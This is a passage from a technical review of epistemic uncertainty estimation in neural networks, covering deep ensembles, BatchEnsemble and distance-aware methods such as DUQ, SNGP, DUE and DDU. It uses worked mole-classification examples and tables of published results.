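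Toure and Stephens prove that the loss from using the best rank-r approximation of a matrix is small if its singular values, which measure the strength of its independent components, fall off quickly after the first r. They also prove that the complexity term in a standard bound on test error is multiplied by about √(r(m+n)/(mn)), which is one quarter in the example. For the network they checked, that bound exceeded 1, the largest possible error rate, once the rank passed about 11. A second kind of bound was far above 1 at every rank, so these bounds do little to guarantee performance.

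The experiments compare the method with an ensemble of five separately trained networks. One task is to predict deaths in intensive care from 44 clinical measurements in the MIMIC-III hospital database, with newborns' records as out-of-distribution inputs. Another is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 data set), with news articles as out-of-distribution inputs. Both tasks use mutual information as the score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

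| | Low-rank Bayesian | Full mean-field | Five-member ensemble | Single ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care** | | | | |
| AUROC for predicting death | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.433 | 0.401 | 0.300 | 0.284 |
| AUROC for detecting newborns | 0.802 | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.500 |
| Parameters | 13,600 | 44,800 | 112,000 | 22,400 |
| **Film reviews** | | | | |
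| Accuracy | 0.806 | 0.752 | 0.825 | 0.812 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.527 | 0.552 | 0.434 | 0.490 |
| AUROC for detecting news | 0.640 | 0.622 | 0.657 | 0.500 |
| Parameters | 1.5 million | 19.8 million | 49.6 million | 9.9 million |

The low-rank network detected newborns better than the ensemble, but the ensemble's result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.061 over five repetitions. On film reviews the ensemble was slightly better at detection. The ensemble gave clearly better class probabilities on both tasks, and so did the single ordinary network, which had a lower negative log-likelihood than the low-rank network both times. The single network's detection score of 0.5 is not a meaningful baseline, because one network has no disagreement to measure. The low-rank posterior adds a usable epistemic score but gives worse class probabilities.

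The low-rank network reduces training time less than it reduces the number of parameters. On film reviews it had about 33 times fewer parameters than the ensemble, and complete training took 8.2 minutes against 64.7. In a benchmark with equal training steps, one pass was roughly three times faster, at 5.9 seconds against 19.0, while full mean-field inference took 6.5 seconds. On the smaller networks, training was hardly faster. Toure and Stephens also trained an ensemble of five low-rank Bayesian networks on the film reviews, which substantially improved both calibration and the detection of news articles over a single one.

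## Deep ensembles: how they are built and what is proved about them

A Bayesian neural network draws its members from a distribution over weights that must first be approximated. A deep ensemble avoids this approximation. Its members are copies of the same network, trained separately, that differ because of randomness in training.

### The recipe

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train every member with the same architecture on the whole data set. They randomise only the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Each network minimises a proper scoring rule, usually the negative log-likelihood. The members never interact, so they can train in parallel. For a new input, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' class probabilities. They recommend using five members (M =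 5).

The original recipe optionally includes adversarial training, which adds a copy of each example with every input value shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This helped on handwritten digits, but on photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as M grew. Later work often omits adversarial training.

Older ensemble methods also vary the training data. In bagging, each member trains on N examples drawn with replacement from the N available. A sample misses a given example with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, which fits the general experience that deep networks improve with more data.

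Ensemble members trained on the same data differ only because a deep network's loss has many minima. If the one-weight mole classifier sigmoid(wx), where w can be any number, is trained with weight decay on a single malignant mole, the loss has exactly one minimum. Every random start leads there, so all the members agree on every input. The ensemble then has zero epistemic uncertainty after one example, while the Bayesian posterior is still wide. The spread of a deep ensemble therefore depends on the shape of the loss as well as on the amount of data.

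### A worked example, and a ceiling on the epistemic term

Suppose five members give a mole these probabilities of being malignant:

| Member | Probability of malignant | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from the average prediction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

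The averaged prediction is (0.71, 0.29), with a total entropy of 0.87 bits. The members' average entropy, the aleatoric part, is 0.67 bits, which leaves 0.20 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The last column gives the same 0.20 because mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from their mean. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement by the sum of these divergences, here 1.01 bits, which is M times the epistemic term.

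Member 5 accounts for about half of the disagreement. The epistemic term for the other four members is only 0.08 bits, so an estimate from five members can depend heavily on one training run.

Averaging the probabilities also improves on the members' average log loss, whatever the label turns out to be. If the mole is malignant, the averaged prediction has a negative log-likelihood of 0.34, against an average of 0.42 for the members. If it is benign, the figures are 1.24 and 1.64. No ensemble can do worse than its members' average, because the negative logarithm is convex, but its best single member may still beat it.

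The epistemic term has a ceiling that depends on M. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, writes it as the mutual information between the label Y and the index J of a member picked at random. Every member is equally likely, so J has an entropy of log₂ M, and knowing Y cannot remove more uncertainty about J than there was to begin with:

$$I(Y;J)=H(J)-H(J\mid Y)\le H(J)=\log_2 M$$

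The epistemic term is at most 1 bit for an ensemble of two members and 2.32 bits for an ensemble of five. It also cannot exceed log₂ K, the largest possible total entropy for K classes, so in a two-class problem the limit is 1 bit however large the ensemble. On a task with 1,000 classes, total entropy can reach 9.97 bits, but the epistemic term of a five-member ensemble is still limited to 2.32 bits. It reaches that limit only if no two members give any probability to the same class.

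The estimate is too low on average, even when it is far from the ceiling. Entropy is concave, so the expected entropy of the averaged prediction rises with the number of members, while the expected average entropy of the members stays the same. Epistemic values from ensembles of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

Estimating class probabilities takes fewer members, and most of the gain comes from the first few. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured a negative log-likelihood of 0.959 for one network, 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten. The error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1% to 18.7%.

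### Why separately trained networks disagree

Averaging reduces only the errors that members do not share. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M. With five members, this variance is 8% lower than a single member's if ρ is 0.9 and 40% lower if ρ is 0.5. Members therefore need to be accurate and to have weakly correlated errors.

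Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, proposed that networks trained from different random starts reach different peaks of the posterior, which correspond to different functions, whereas the usual Bayesian approximations stay around one peak. To test this, they trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They then generated more networks around each solution by stepping in random directions, applying dropout, or sampling from one of two Gaussians fitted to the last part of training. One Gaussian treated the weights as independent, and the other let them vary together along a few directions, much as SWAG does.

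Two separately trained networks had nearly orthogonal weight vectors. Different weights can give the same function, so a better measure of how the networks differed was the fraction of test images on which they predicted different classes. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed with one another, while networks from different random starts disagreed far more. Networks sampled around one solution made predictions close to that solution's, even when their weights had moved a long way from it.

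Inaccurate networks disagree more often just because they make more mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement by the sampled network's error rate. A network with 90% accuracy that differs from the reference on 8% of the images scores 0.8. Separately trained networks combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the four sampling methods did. The gap was wider on harder tasks and with stronger networks, including a 50-layer network on ImageNet.

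Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues had shown in 2018 that continuous paths of low loss connect separately trained solutions, so the picture of isolated peaks is a simplification. The argument needs only that the function changes considerably along such a path, which it does. A more serious limitation is that these experiments compare amounts of disagreement without establishing the right amount. Five networks could disagree much more than samples around one solution and still disagree too little, or they could disagree too much.

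### What the spread measures

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that deep ensembles are a form of Bayesian inference rather than an alternative to it. They define the Bayesian approach as averaging predictions over many plausible weight settings. An ensemble does this with a few points in different basins, the regions of low loss around separate minima, and these points need not be samples from the posterior. Because the integral over weights must be approximated with only a few points, a second point in the same basin adds little, while one in a new basin adds a different explanation of the data. In their experiments, ensembles came closer to the exact Bayesian prediction than standard Bayesian approximations did.

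This argument assumes that the solutions found by training contribute most of the integral, and that weighting them equally changes the average little. Suppose that one basin holds 90% of the posterior probability and predicts malignancy with probability 0.9, while another holds 10% and predicts 0.2. The Bayesian average is 0.83. If random starts end up in each basin half the time, a large ensemble averages 0.55. The argument also covers only the averaged prediction, so even when it holds, the ensemble's spread around that average may differ from the posterior's.

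Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the allowed models is true and gradually selects it as data accumulate, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do better when none of them is true.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, put both approaches into one mathematical framework. Instead of searching for the best weights, consider searching for the best distribution Q over weights:

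$$\min_Q\;\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\mathrm{loss}(w)]+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

The loss has many minima as a function of w, but its average over Q is linear in Q, and the divergence from the prior is convex. The problem over distributions therefore has a single minimum. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood summed over the training data, the minimum is at the exact posterior, by the identity that underlies variational inference.

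The members of an ensemble together approximate Q. Ordinary training drops the divergence term from the objective and minimizes the loss for each member separately. The share of members that reach each minimum depends on how many random starting points lead to it, and need not match its posterior probability. Wild and colleagues describe how the distribution of members changes during training with Wasserstein gradient flows, which move a distribution so that an objective steadily decreases. They use this to derive new ensembles whose members interact during training, and they prove that these converge to the unique global minimum of the full objective. The proof does not cover standard ensembles, whose members are trained independently.

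Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, ask instead how much the prediction would change if someone repeated the whole procedure. They begin with the Bayesian mutual information and prove that with n training examples, for large n, it is approximately

$$I\approx\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k}$$

in natural-log units. Here p_k is the true probability of class k, and σ_k²/n is the sampling variance of the model's prediction for it. With two classes, this is the variance of the prediction divided by 2p(1 − p). The same expansion works well for the five members in the table. Their variance is 0.056 and their mean is 0.71, which gives 0.198 bits against the exact 0.203. The formula also explains why a given scatter of probabilities yields more mutual information near 0 or 1 than near 0.5.

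Since sampling variance governs this quantity, Jain and Bates estimate it with the bootstrap. They retrain the network many times, each time with new random weights on the training examples, and compute the mutual information across the retrained networks. Under their assumptions, the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian quantity tends to 1. The estimate splits exactly into one part due to the reweighted data and another due to the random seed, which sets the initial network weights and the shuffling and is the only thing a deep ensemble varies.

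To measure the parts, they trained an ensemble on each of many reweighted copies of the data. For CIFAR-10, they trained 25 ensembles of 25 networks each. They then compared the quantities across test inputs by fitting lines through the origin. In the table below, a value of 1 means that a quantity is the same size as the seed part.

| Data set | Training examples | Data part, relative to seed part | Deep ensemble's estimate, relative to seed part |
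|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| AG News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The seed part was larger every time, and ordinary ensembles reproduced it well, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the estimate from a method that is correct for large samples. By the table's figures, an ensemble recovers roughly 88% of the full bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 but only about half on the skin lesions, where data are scarcest and epistemic uncertainty matters most.

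A larger difficulty is that the proof assumes that one of the allowed models is true, that the data identify its parameters, and that training finds the best fit exactly. Under those conditions the seed has no lasting effect and the whole estimate comes from the data, whereas in the experiments most of it comes from the seed. The theorem therefore justifies the data-driven part of the estimate, which deep ensembles leave out. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Assuming that one of the allowed models is true also rules out errors that all members share, which simulations with a known answer can expose.

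They advise training a larger ensemble when the seed part dominates, since that may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. This is sensible for prediction, but it fits poorly with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as what more data would reduce, because a larger ensemble can average away the effect of the seed without any new data.

### Infinitely wide networks

One setting permits an exact answer. As the layers of a network grow infinitely wide, training by very small steps on squared error becomes a linear process that mathematicians can solve. Consider one training input a with target y, and a new input x. The network starts as a random function f₀ and ends as

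$$f(x)=f_0(x)+c\,\bigl(y-f_0(a)\bigr)$$

Training changes the output at the training input a by y − f₀(a), and changes the output at x by a fixed fraction c of that amount. The neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step at one input moves the output at another, determines c. Only f₀(x) − c·f₀(a) varies across random starts. This term does not contain the target y, so in this limit the spread of an ensemble depends on where the training inputs lie and not on their labels.

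Suppose f₀ has variance 1 at both inputs and covariance 0.8 between them, and c is 0.5. The ensemble's variance at x is 1 + 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.45. Bayes' rule, starting from the same random functions, would give c = 0.8 and a variance of 0.36. The ensemble matches a Bayesian posterior only if training gives the same c as Bayes' rule, and in general it doesn't.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to connect ensembles to random network distillation, which needs less computation. This method trains one network to copy the outputs of another, whose random weights stay fixed, on the training inputs. The copy is good near those inputs and poor elsewhere, so its squared error can serve as a measure of novelty. The error follows the same equation as an ensemble member, with the initial difference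 between the two networks in place of f₀. That difference has twice the variance of one random network. Zanger and colleagues prove that half the average squared error over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks.

Zanger and colleagues also show how to make the method Bayesian. They replace the fixed random target with a random function chosen so that the initial differences between network and target have the neural tangent kernel as their covariance. Each copying error is then an exact sample from a centred Bayesian posterior. He et al. (2020) had modified deep ensembles in a similar way. In a simulation with ten training points, Zanger and colleagues compared 512 separately trained networks with one distillation model with 512 outputs. The two measures of uncertainty moved closer together as the networks became wider, including at widths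 common in practice.

The theorems require infinite width, continuous training and squared error, so they do not cover ordinary classifiers with softmax outputs. They also exclude feature learning, in which hidden layers adapt to the data. As a result, the K outputs of a single network vary independently even though they share every hidden layer. Zanger and colleagues call this independence an artefact of the infinite-width limit, and experiments with networks of ordinary size show how much the results depend on that limit.

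### Members that share weights

Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, so researchers have tried to build members that share most of their weights. Gillis and Trappenberg review many designs. Snapshot ensembles save several versions of one network during a single training run, while the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. TreeNets share the early layers and then split into separate branches. Masksembles switch off units according to a few fixed, overlapping masks, a compromise between dropout and separate networks. In all of these designs, the members disagree less than separately trained networks do, and snapshots usually stay in one basin.

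BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in *BatchEnsemble* (2020), goes furthest in sharing. Each layer has one weight matrix W for all members, and member i adds only two vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ:

$$W_i=W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}$$

Here ∘ denotes entrywise multiplication. Each member rescales the layer's inputs by sᵢ and its outputs by rᵢ, and one batched run of the network computes all the members. Wen and colleagues reported that the method improved accuracy and uncertainty as typical ensembles do, without needing as much computation and memory.

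Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained an 18-layer network for 75 epochs (passes through the data), with four members per method, and repeated everything with five seeds. They evaluated the methods on the ordinary test set, on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same photographs with heavy artificial corruption, and on photographs of house numbers as out-of-distribution inputs.

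| | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10 test set** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| ECE | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Epistemic term | none | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| **Corrupted photographs** | | | | |
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.545 | 2.054 | 1.682 | 2.357 |
| Epistemic term | none | 0.088 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
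| **House numbers** | | | | |
| AUROC for detection, by confidence | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 | 0.888 |
| Epistemic term | none | 0.122 | 0.277 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble had almost the same accuracy and calibration as one network, and its epistemic term was 18 to 28 times smaller than the deep ensemble's. On MNIST, with a small network and four members, Zamyatin and colleagues found that the BatchEnsemble members predicted the same class for nearly every image and had almost identical weights. A variant with more flexible perturbations raised the epistemic term on house numbers to 0.043 but lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 93.1%.

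They also give a theoretical reason. In BatchEnsemble, dividing one member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, must give a matrix of rank 1. The result cannot be the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), for example, because 1 × 4 differs from 2 × 3. The combinations of weights that BatchEnsemble can represent therefore have zero volume in the space available to a deep ensemble. This argument is weak by itself, because the low-rank Bayesian network of Toure and Stephens is also restricted to a set of zero volume and still produces a usable epistemic score. The measured agreement between members is stronger evidence.

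The original BatchEnsemble experiments used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that the extra capacity produced much of the reported gain, but they did not repeat those settings. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results on tabular data and time series, where the method roughly matched deep ensembles on accuracy and on scores for the predictive distribution.

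The breakdown of the uncertainty is less favourable to BatchEnsemble. In one test, a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble were trained to predict Californian house prices without the examples that had extreme values of two important variables, then tested on those examples. Both had an epistemic variance of 0.001 on familiar data. On the extreme examples their prediction errors were nearly the same, but the epistemic variance rose to 0.386 for the deep ensemble and only 0.073 for BatchEnsemble. Sharing weights can therefore preserve the quality of the predictions while removing most of the members' disagreement about unfamiliar inputs.

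### Epistemic collapse in large networks

Kirsch describes a way to lose disagreement without sharing any weights. Suppose that someone groups the members of a large ensemble into smaller ensembles and treats each group's average as a single member. The mutual information of all the members then splits in two:

$$\underbrace{I(Y;\text{member})}_{\text{all disagreement}}=\underbrace{I(Y;\text{group})}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{I(Y;\text{member}\mid\text{group})}_{\text{within groups}}$$

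If four ensemble members predict 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05, their epistemic term is 0.71 bits. If each 0.95 is paired with a 0.05, both pairs average 0.5, so the disagreement between pairs is zero. As groups of randomly chosen members grow, their averages approach the same value and the epistemic term between groups tends to zero, even though the individual members disagree as much as before.

To demonstrate this, Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into equal groups of every possible size, from one network to twelve. As the groups grew, the epistemic term on photographs of house numbers shrank, and the AUROC for detecting those photographs slowly declined.

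Kirsch proposes, more speculatively, that a single wide network behaves like such a group because its layers average over many internal units. If so, ensembles of wide networks would underestimate epistemic uncertainty. He tested ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, on MNIST, using pictures of clothing as out-of-distribution inputs. The smallest network had 64 and 32 hidden units, and he multiplied both numbers by a width factor to get the others.

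| Width factor | Epistemic term on clothing minus that on digits | AUROC for detecting clothing, by epistemic term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.835 |
| 4 | 0.169 | 0.840 |
| 8 | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| 32 | 0.099 | 0.847 |
| 64 | 0.104 | 0.848 |
| 128 | 0.100 | 0.848 |

In wider networks, the gap in epistemic uncertainty between clothing and digits fell by almost half, but the AUROC rose slightly, so they ranked the inputs at least as well. A user who set a fixed uncertainty threshold for flagging unfamiliar inputs on a small network would miss many of them after switching to a large one. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who first reported the effect of width in 2024, found that detection deteriorated significantly on CIFAR-10, so the good detection on digits does not generalise.

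As evidence for hidden averaging, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network (width factor 64) by learning which rows and columns of its weight matrices to keep. The extracted networks recovered most of the epistemic uncertainty of a fully trained ensemble of the same width. But the procedure rewards the ten for being different, so the result shows only that a wide network contains different sub-networks that fit the data. It doesn't show that the wide network's output is an average of them. When total entropy was used to detect clothing, the extracted ensemble did worse than the wide network it came from. Kirsch says the results are consistent with his explanation but don't prove it.

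Kirsch also links the collapse to the theory of infinitely wide networks, arguing that all random starts lead to the same function in that limit. The formula for f(x) contradicts this, because f₀(x) − c·f₀(a) generally varies from start to start at any width. In that theory the spread levels off at a positive value, and Kirsch's figures also level off, at about 0.10 from a width factor of 32 onwards. His networks are classifiers of finite width, so this match is only suggestive, but it is some evidence that the disagreement does not vanish as networks grow.

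## Distance-aware networks: how they are built and what is proved about them

A distance-aware method estimates epistemic uncertainty from an input's position in feature space, so unlike Bayesian networks and deep ensembles, it needs only one set of weights and one run of the network. This works only if unfamiliar inputs land far from familiar ones in feature space, which ordinary training does not ensure.

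### Feature collapse

Training rewards a classifier only for separating its classes, so the network may discard all other differences between inputs. It can then map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, which is called feature collapse.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give a simple case. Each input has two measurements, both drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the label is the sign of the first one, apart from rare errors. The best classifier ignores the second measurement. It gives the input (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), although no training example had a second measurement anywhere near 1,000. If that measurement is a patient's test result, the network ought to flag it. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, ignoring it is right. The labels can't settle which case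 applies.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), by the same group, illustrates the effect with a network trained to separate two clouds of points in a plane. The network squeezed the whole plane almost onto a line, and it mapped a point far from both clouds to a position among the features of one class.

### Bounding distances from both sides

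The usual remedy is to make the feature map f roughly preserve distances:

$$L_1\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|f(x)-f(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\,\|x-x'\|,\qquad 0<L_1<L_2$$

A function that satisfies both inequalities is called bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound rules out collapse. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way, which would hurt accuracy on new data.

One way to pursue these bounds is a gradient penalty. If s(x) is the sum of the network's class scores, training adds this term to the loss:

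$$\lambda\,\bigl(\|\nabla_x s(x)\|^2-1\bigr)^2$$

The penalty applies to slopes below 1 as well as above 1. In their 2020 experiments, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that penalising only slopes above 1 was not enough. They acknowledge that their explanation is speculative, because the penalty acts only along the gradient. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so the network can ignore changes in the 3,071 directions perpendicular to the gradient without increasing the penalty.

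Spectral normalisation, the other remedy, needs a network with residual connections, in which each block adds its input to its output and so computes x + g(x). Suppose that g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α below 1. Two inputs can meet only if g moves them towards each other by the full distance between them, which it can't do. The triangle inequality gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\|\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\|x-x'\|$$

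and a stack of B blocks has bounds of (1 − α)^B and (1 + α)^B. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, distances stay within a factor of 0.35 to 2.6. With α = 0.5, the range is 0.001 to 58, which still excludes complete collapse but not near-collapse. At α = 1 the lower bound is zero.

To limit α, the algorithm controls each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After every training step, it computes an estimate λ̂ of this norm and, if λ̂ exceeds a chosen limit c, multiplies the matrix by c/λ̂.

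### DUQ: distance to class centroids

Deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ, is the 2020 method of van Amersfoort and colleagues. It keeps one centroid e_c for each class and scores an input by a radial kernel:

$$K_c(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tfrac1n\|W_c f(x)-e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

W_c is a learned matrix that projects the features to n numbers, and σ sets how fast the kernel value K_c decays with distance. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) writes the uncertainty as 1 − max K_c. With σ = 0.1, a mole whose projected features differ from the malignant centroid by 0.05 per coordinate has a kernel value of 0.88. If they differ by 0.5 per coordinate, the value is about 0.000004.

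For each class c, training minimises the binary cross-entropy between K_c and a label that is 1 if the example belongs to c and 0 otherwise. Each centroid is a running average of the projected features of its class's examples, and the gradient penalty discourages collapse.

The kernel values need not sum to one, so DUQ doesn't return a class probability vector, let alone a distribution over such vectors. Its single score also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. For a kind of mole that is malignant half the time, the loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5, which gives an uncertainty of 0.5. An unfamiliar mole also scores 0.5 if it is at the same distance from one centroid and far from the other. Hofman and colleagues therefore treat the score as total uncertainty in their software and don't decompose it.

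DUQ is hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes failures to reach reasonable quality on data sets with 100 and 1,000 classes, attributes them to the gradient penalty, and replaces the penalty with spectral normalisation. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's feature extractor with a network that has built-in bi-Lipschitz bounds, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

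### SNGP: a Gaussian process as the last layer

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process gives two inputs similar logits if their features h and h′ are close, as measured by the kernel exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2).

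An exact Gaussian process must invert a matrix with one row per training example. SNGP avoids this with D random features, usually 1,024:

$$\Phi(h)=\sqrt{2/D}\;\cos(-Wh+b),\qquad \text{logit}_k=\Phi(h)^\top\beta_k,\qquad \beta_k\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The entries of W and b are random numbers that training never changes. For large D, the product Φ(h)ᵀΦ(h′) is close to the kernel, so an ordinary linear layer on top of Φ behaves almost like the Gaussian process. Gradient descent finds the best β̂_k together with the hidden weights. In the last pass through the data, a Laplace approximation adds up the covariance matrix:

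$$\hat\Sigma_k=\Bigl(I+\sum_i s_{ik}\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1},\qquad s_{ik}=\hat p_{ik}(1-\hat p_{ik})$$

Here p̂_ik is the predicted probability of class k for training example i. Each example reduces the uncertainty along its own direction Φ_i, but less so when its prediction is confident. The logit of class k for a new input has mean Φᵀβ̂_k and variance ΦᵀΣ̂_kΦ.

These are the formulas of the last-layer Laplace method with Φ in place of the network's own features. Far from the data, ReLU features can grow without limit, and the mean logit grows with them. The cosines in Φ stay between −1 and 1, so the logits stay bounded and the variance never exceeds about 1.

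### DUE: a deep kernel with inducing points

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE; van Amersfoort et al., 2021) also places a Gaussian process on the features f(x) of a network with residual connections and spectral normalisation. Its deep kernel is k(x, x′) = k̄(f(x), f(x′)), where k̄ is a standard kernel. DUE approximates the process differently, using a small set Z of inducing points, which are learned positions in feature space, to stand in for the training set. Ten points were enough for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

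For each class, training learns a Gaussian with mean m_k and covariance S_k over the function's values at the inducing points. In the standard formulas for such models, the logit of class k has

$$\text{mean}=\mu_k+a^\top(m_k-\mu_k),\qquad \text{variance}=k(x,x)-a^\top(K_Z-S_k)\,a,\qquad a=K_Z^{-1}k_Z(x)$$

where k_Z(x) holds the kernel values between x and the inducing points, and K_Z those among the points themselves. Far from every inducing point a is zero, so the variance returns to its prior value and the mean returns to μ_k. DUE learns the constant μ_k for each class, so nothing forces its probabilities to become equal far from the data.

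Earlier deep-kernel methods put no constraint on the network, and van Amersfoort and colleagues prove that the training objective of these methods encourages collapse. The objective includes a penalty on the logarithm of the determinant of the kernel matrix plus noise. For two training points with kernel value k and noise variance 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k², which falls from 1.21 to 0.21 as k rises from 0 to 1. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by mapping the two points closer together.

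Each group has reported a weakness in the other's approximation. SNGP has finitely many weights β, so enough varied data will determine all of them and make the variance small everywhere, even where there is no data. In a test on one-dimensional data, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that SNGP's uncertainty in an empty region was wide with 1,000 training points and very narrow with a million, while DUE's barely changed. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test comparing random features, which SNGP uses, with inducing points. Away from the data, the inducing-point predictions depended on where the inducing points lay and didn't return to zero, whereas the random-feature predictions did return to zero, with some periodic artefacts.

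### DDU: a density and an entropy

Deep deterministic uncertainty, or DDU, leaves the usual softmax layer in place. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, train a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. They then pass the training set through it once more and compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of the features z in each class. With π_c as the share of examples in class c, the feature density is

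$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

A low density indicates epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty, but it is meaningful only where the density is high. The procedure labels an input out-of-distribution if its density is below a threshold set on the training data, and otherwise labels it ambiguous or clear by its entropy.

The Gaussians could also classify inputs on their own, but Mukhoti and colleagues show that the parameters that best fit the density generally don't give the best-calibrated class probabilities. They therefore keep both models.

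They also prove that softmax entropy can't replace the density. Suppose an ensemble's total entropy is the same for two inputs but its epistemic term is higher for the first. The members' average entropy must be lower for the first input, so at least one member has lower entropy there. A user with only that member would rank the less familiar input as more certain.

### A familiar mole and an unfamiliar one

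Suppose a network maps moles to two features. The training data contain 100 malignant moles close to (2, 0) and 100 benign ones close to (−2, 0). A new mole at (2, 0) is familiar, while one at (2, 3) is unlike anything in the data. For SNGP, assume a single logit for malignancy, the exact kernel, and training moles that lie exactly at their class's point. The most probable logit at (2, 0) is then 3.36. For DDU, let each class have a standard deviation of 0.3 in both directions, and let the softmax layer's logit be 1.7 times the first feature.

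| | Familiar mole (2, 0) | Unfamiliar mole (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **SNGP** | | |
| Mean of the logit | 3.36 | 0.04 |
| Variance of the logit | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Averaged probability of malignant | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Aleatoric part of the entropy | 0.22 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Epistemic part of the entropy | 0.006 bits | 0.14 bits |
| **DDU** | | |
| Probability of malignant | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |
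| Logarithm of the feature density | −0.1 | −50.1 |

SNGP's prediction for the unfamiliar mole falls to 0.51 mainly because the mean goes to zero. Under the shrinkage formula, the extra variance would have lowered the probability only to about 0.945 if the mean had stayed at 3.36. With the mean at zero, most of the plausible probabilities are fairly close to one half, so the entropy decomposition assigns 0.86 of the 1 bit of total entropy to aleatoric uncertainty, although the data contain no ambiguous moles.

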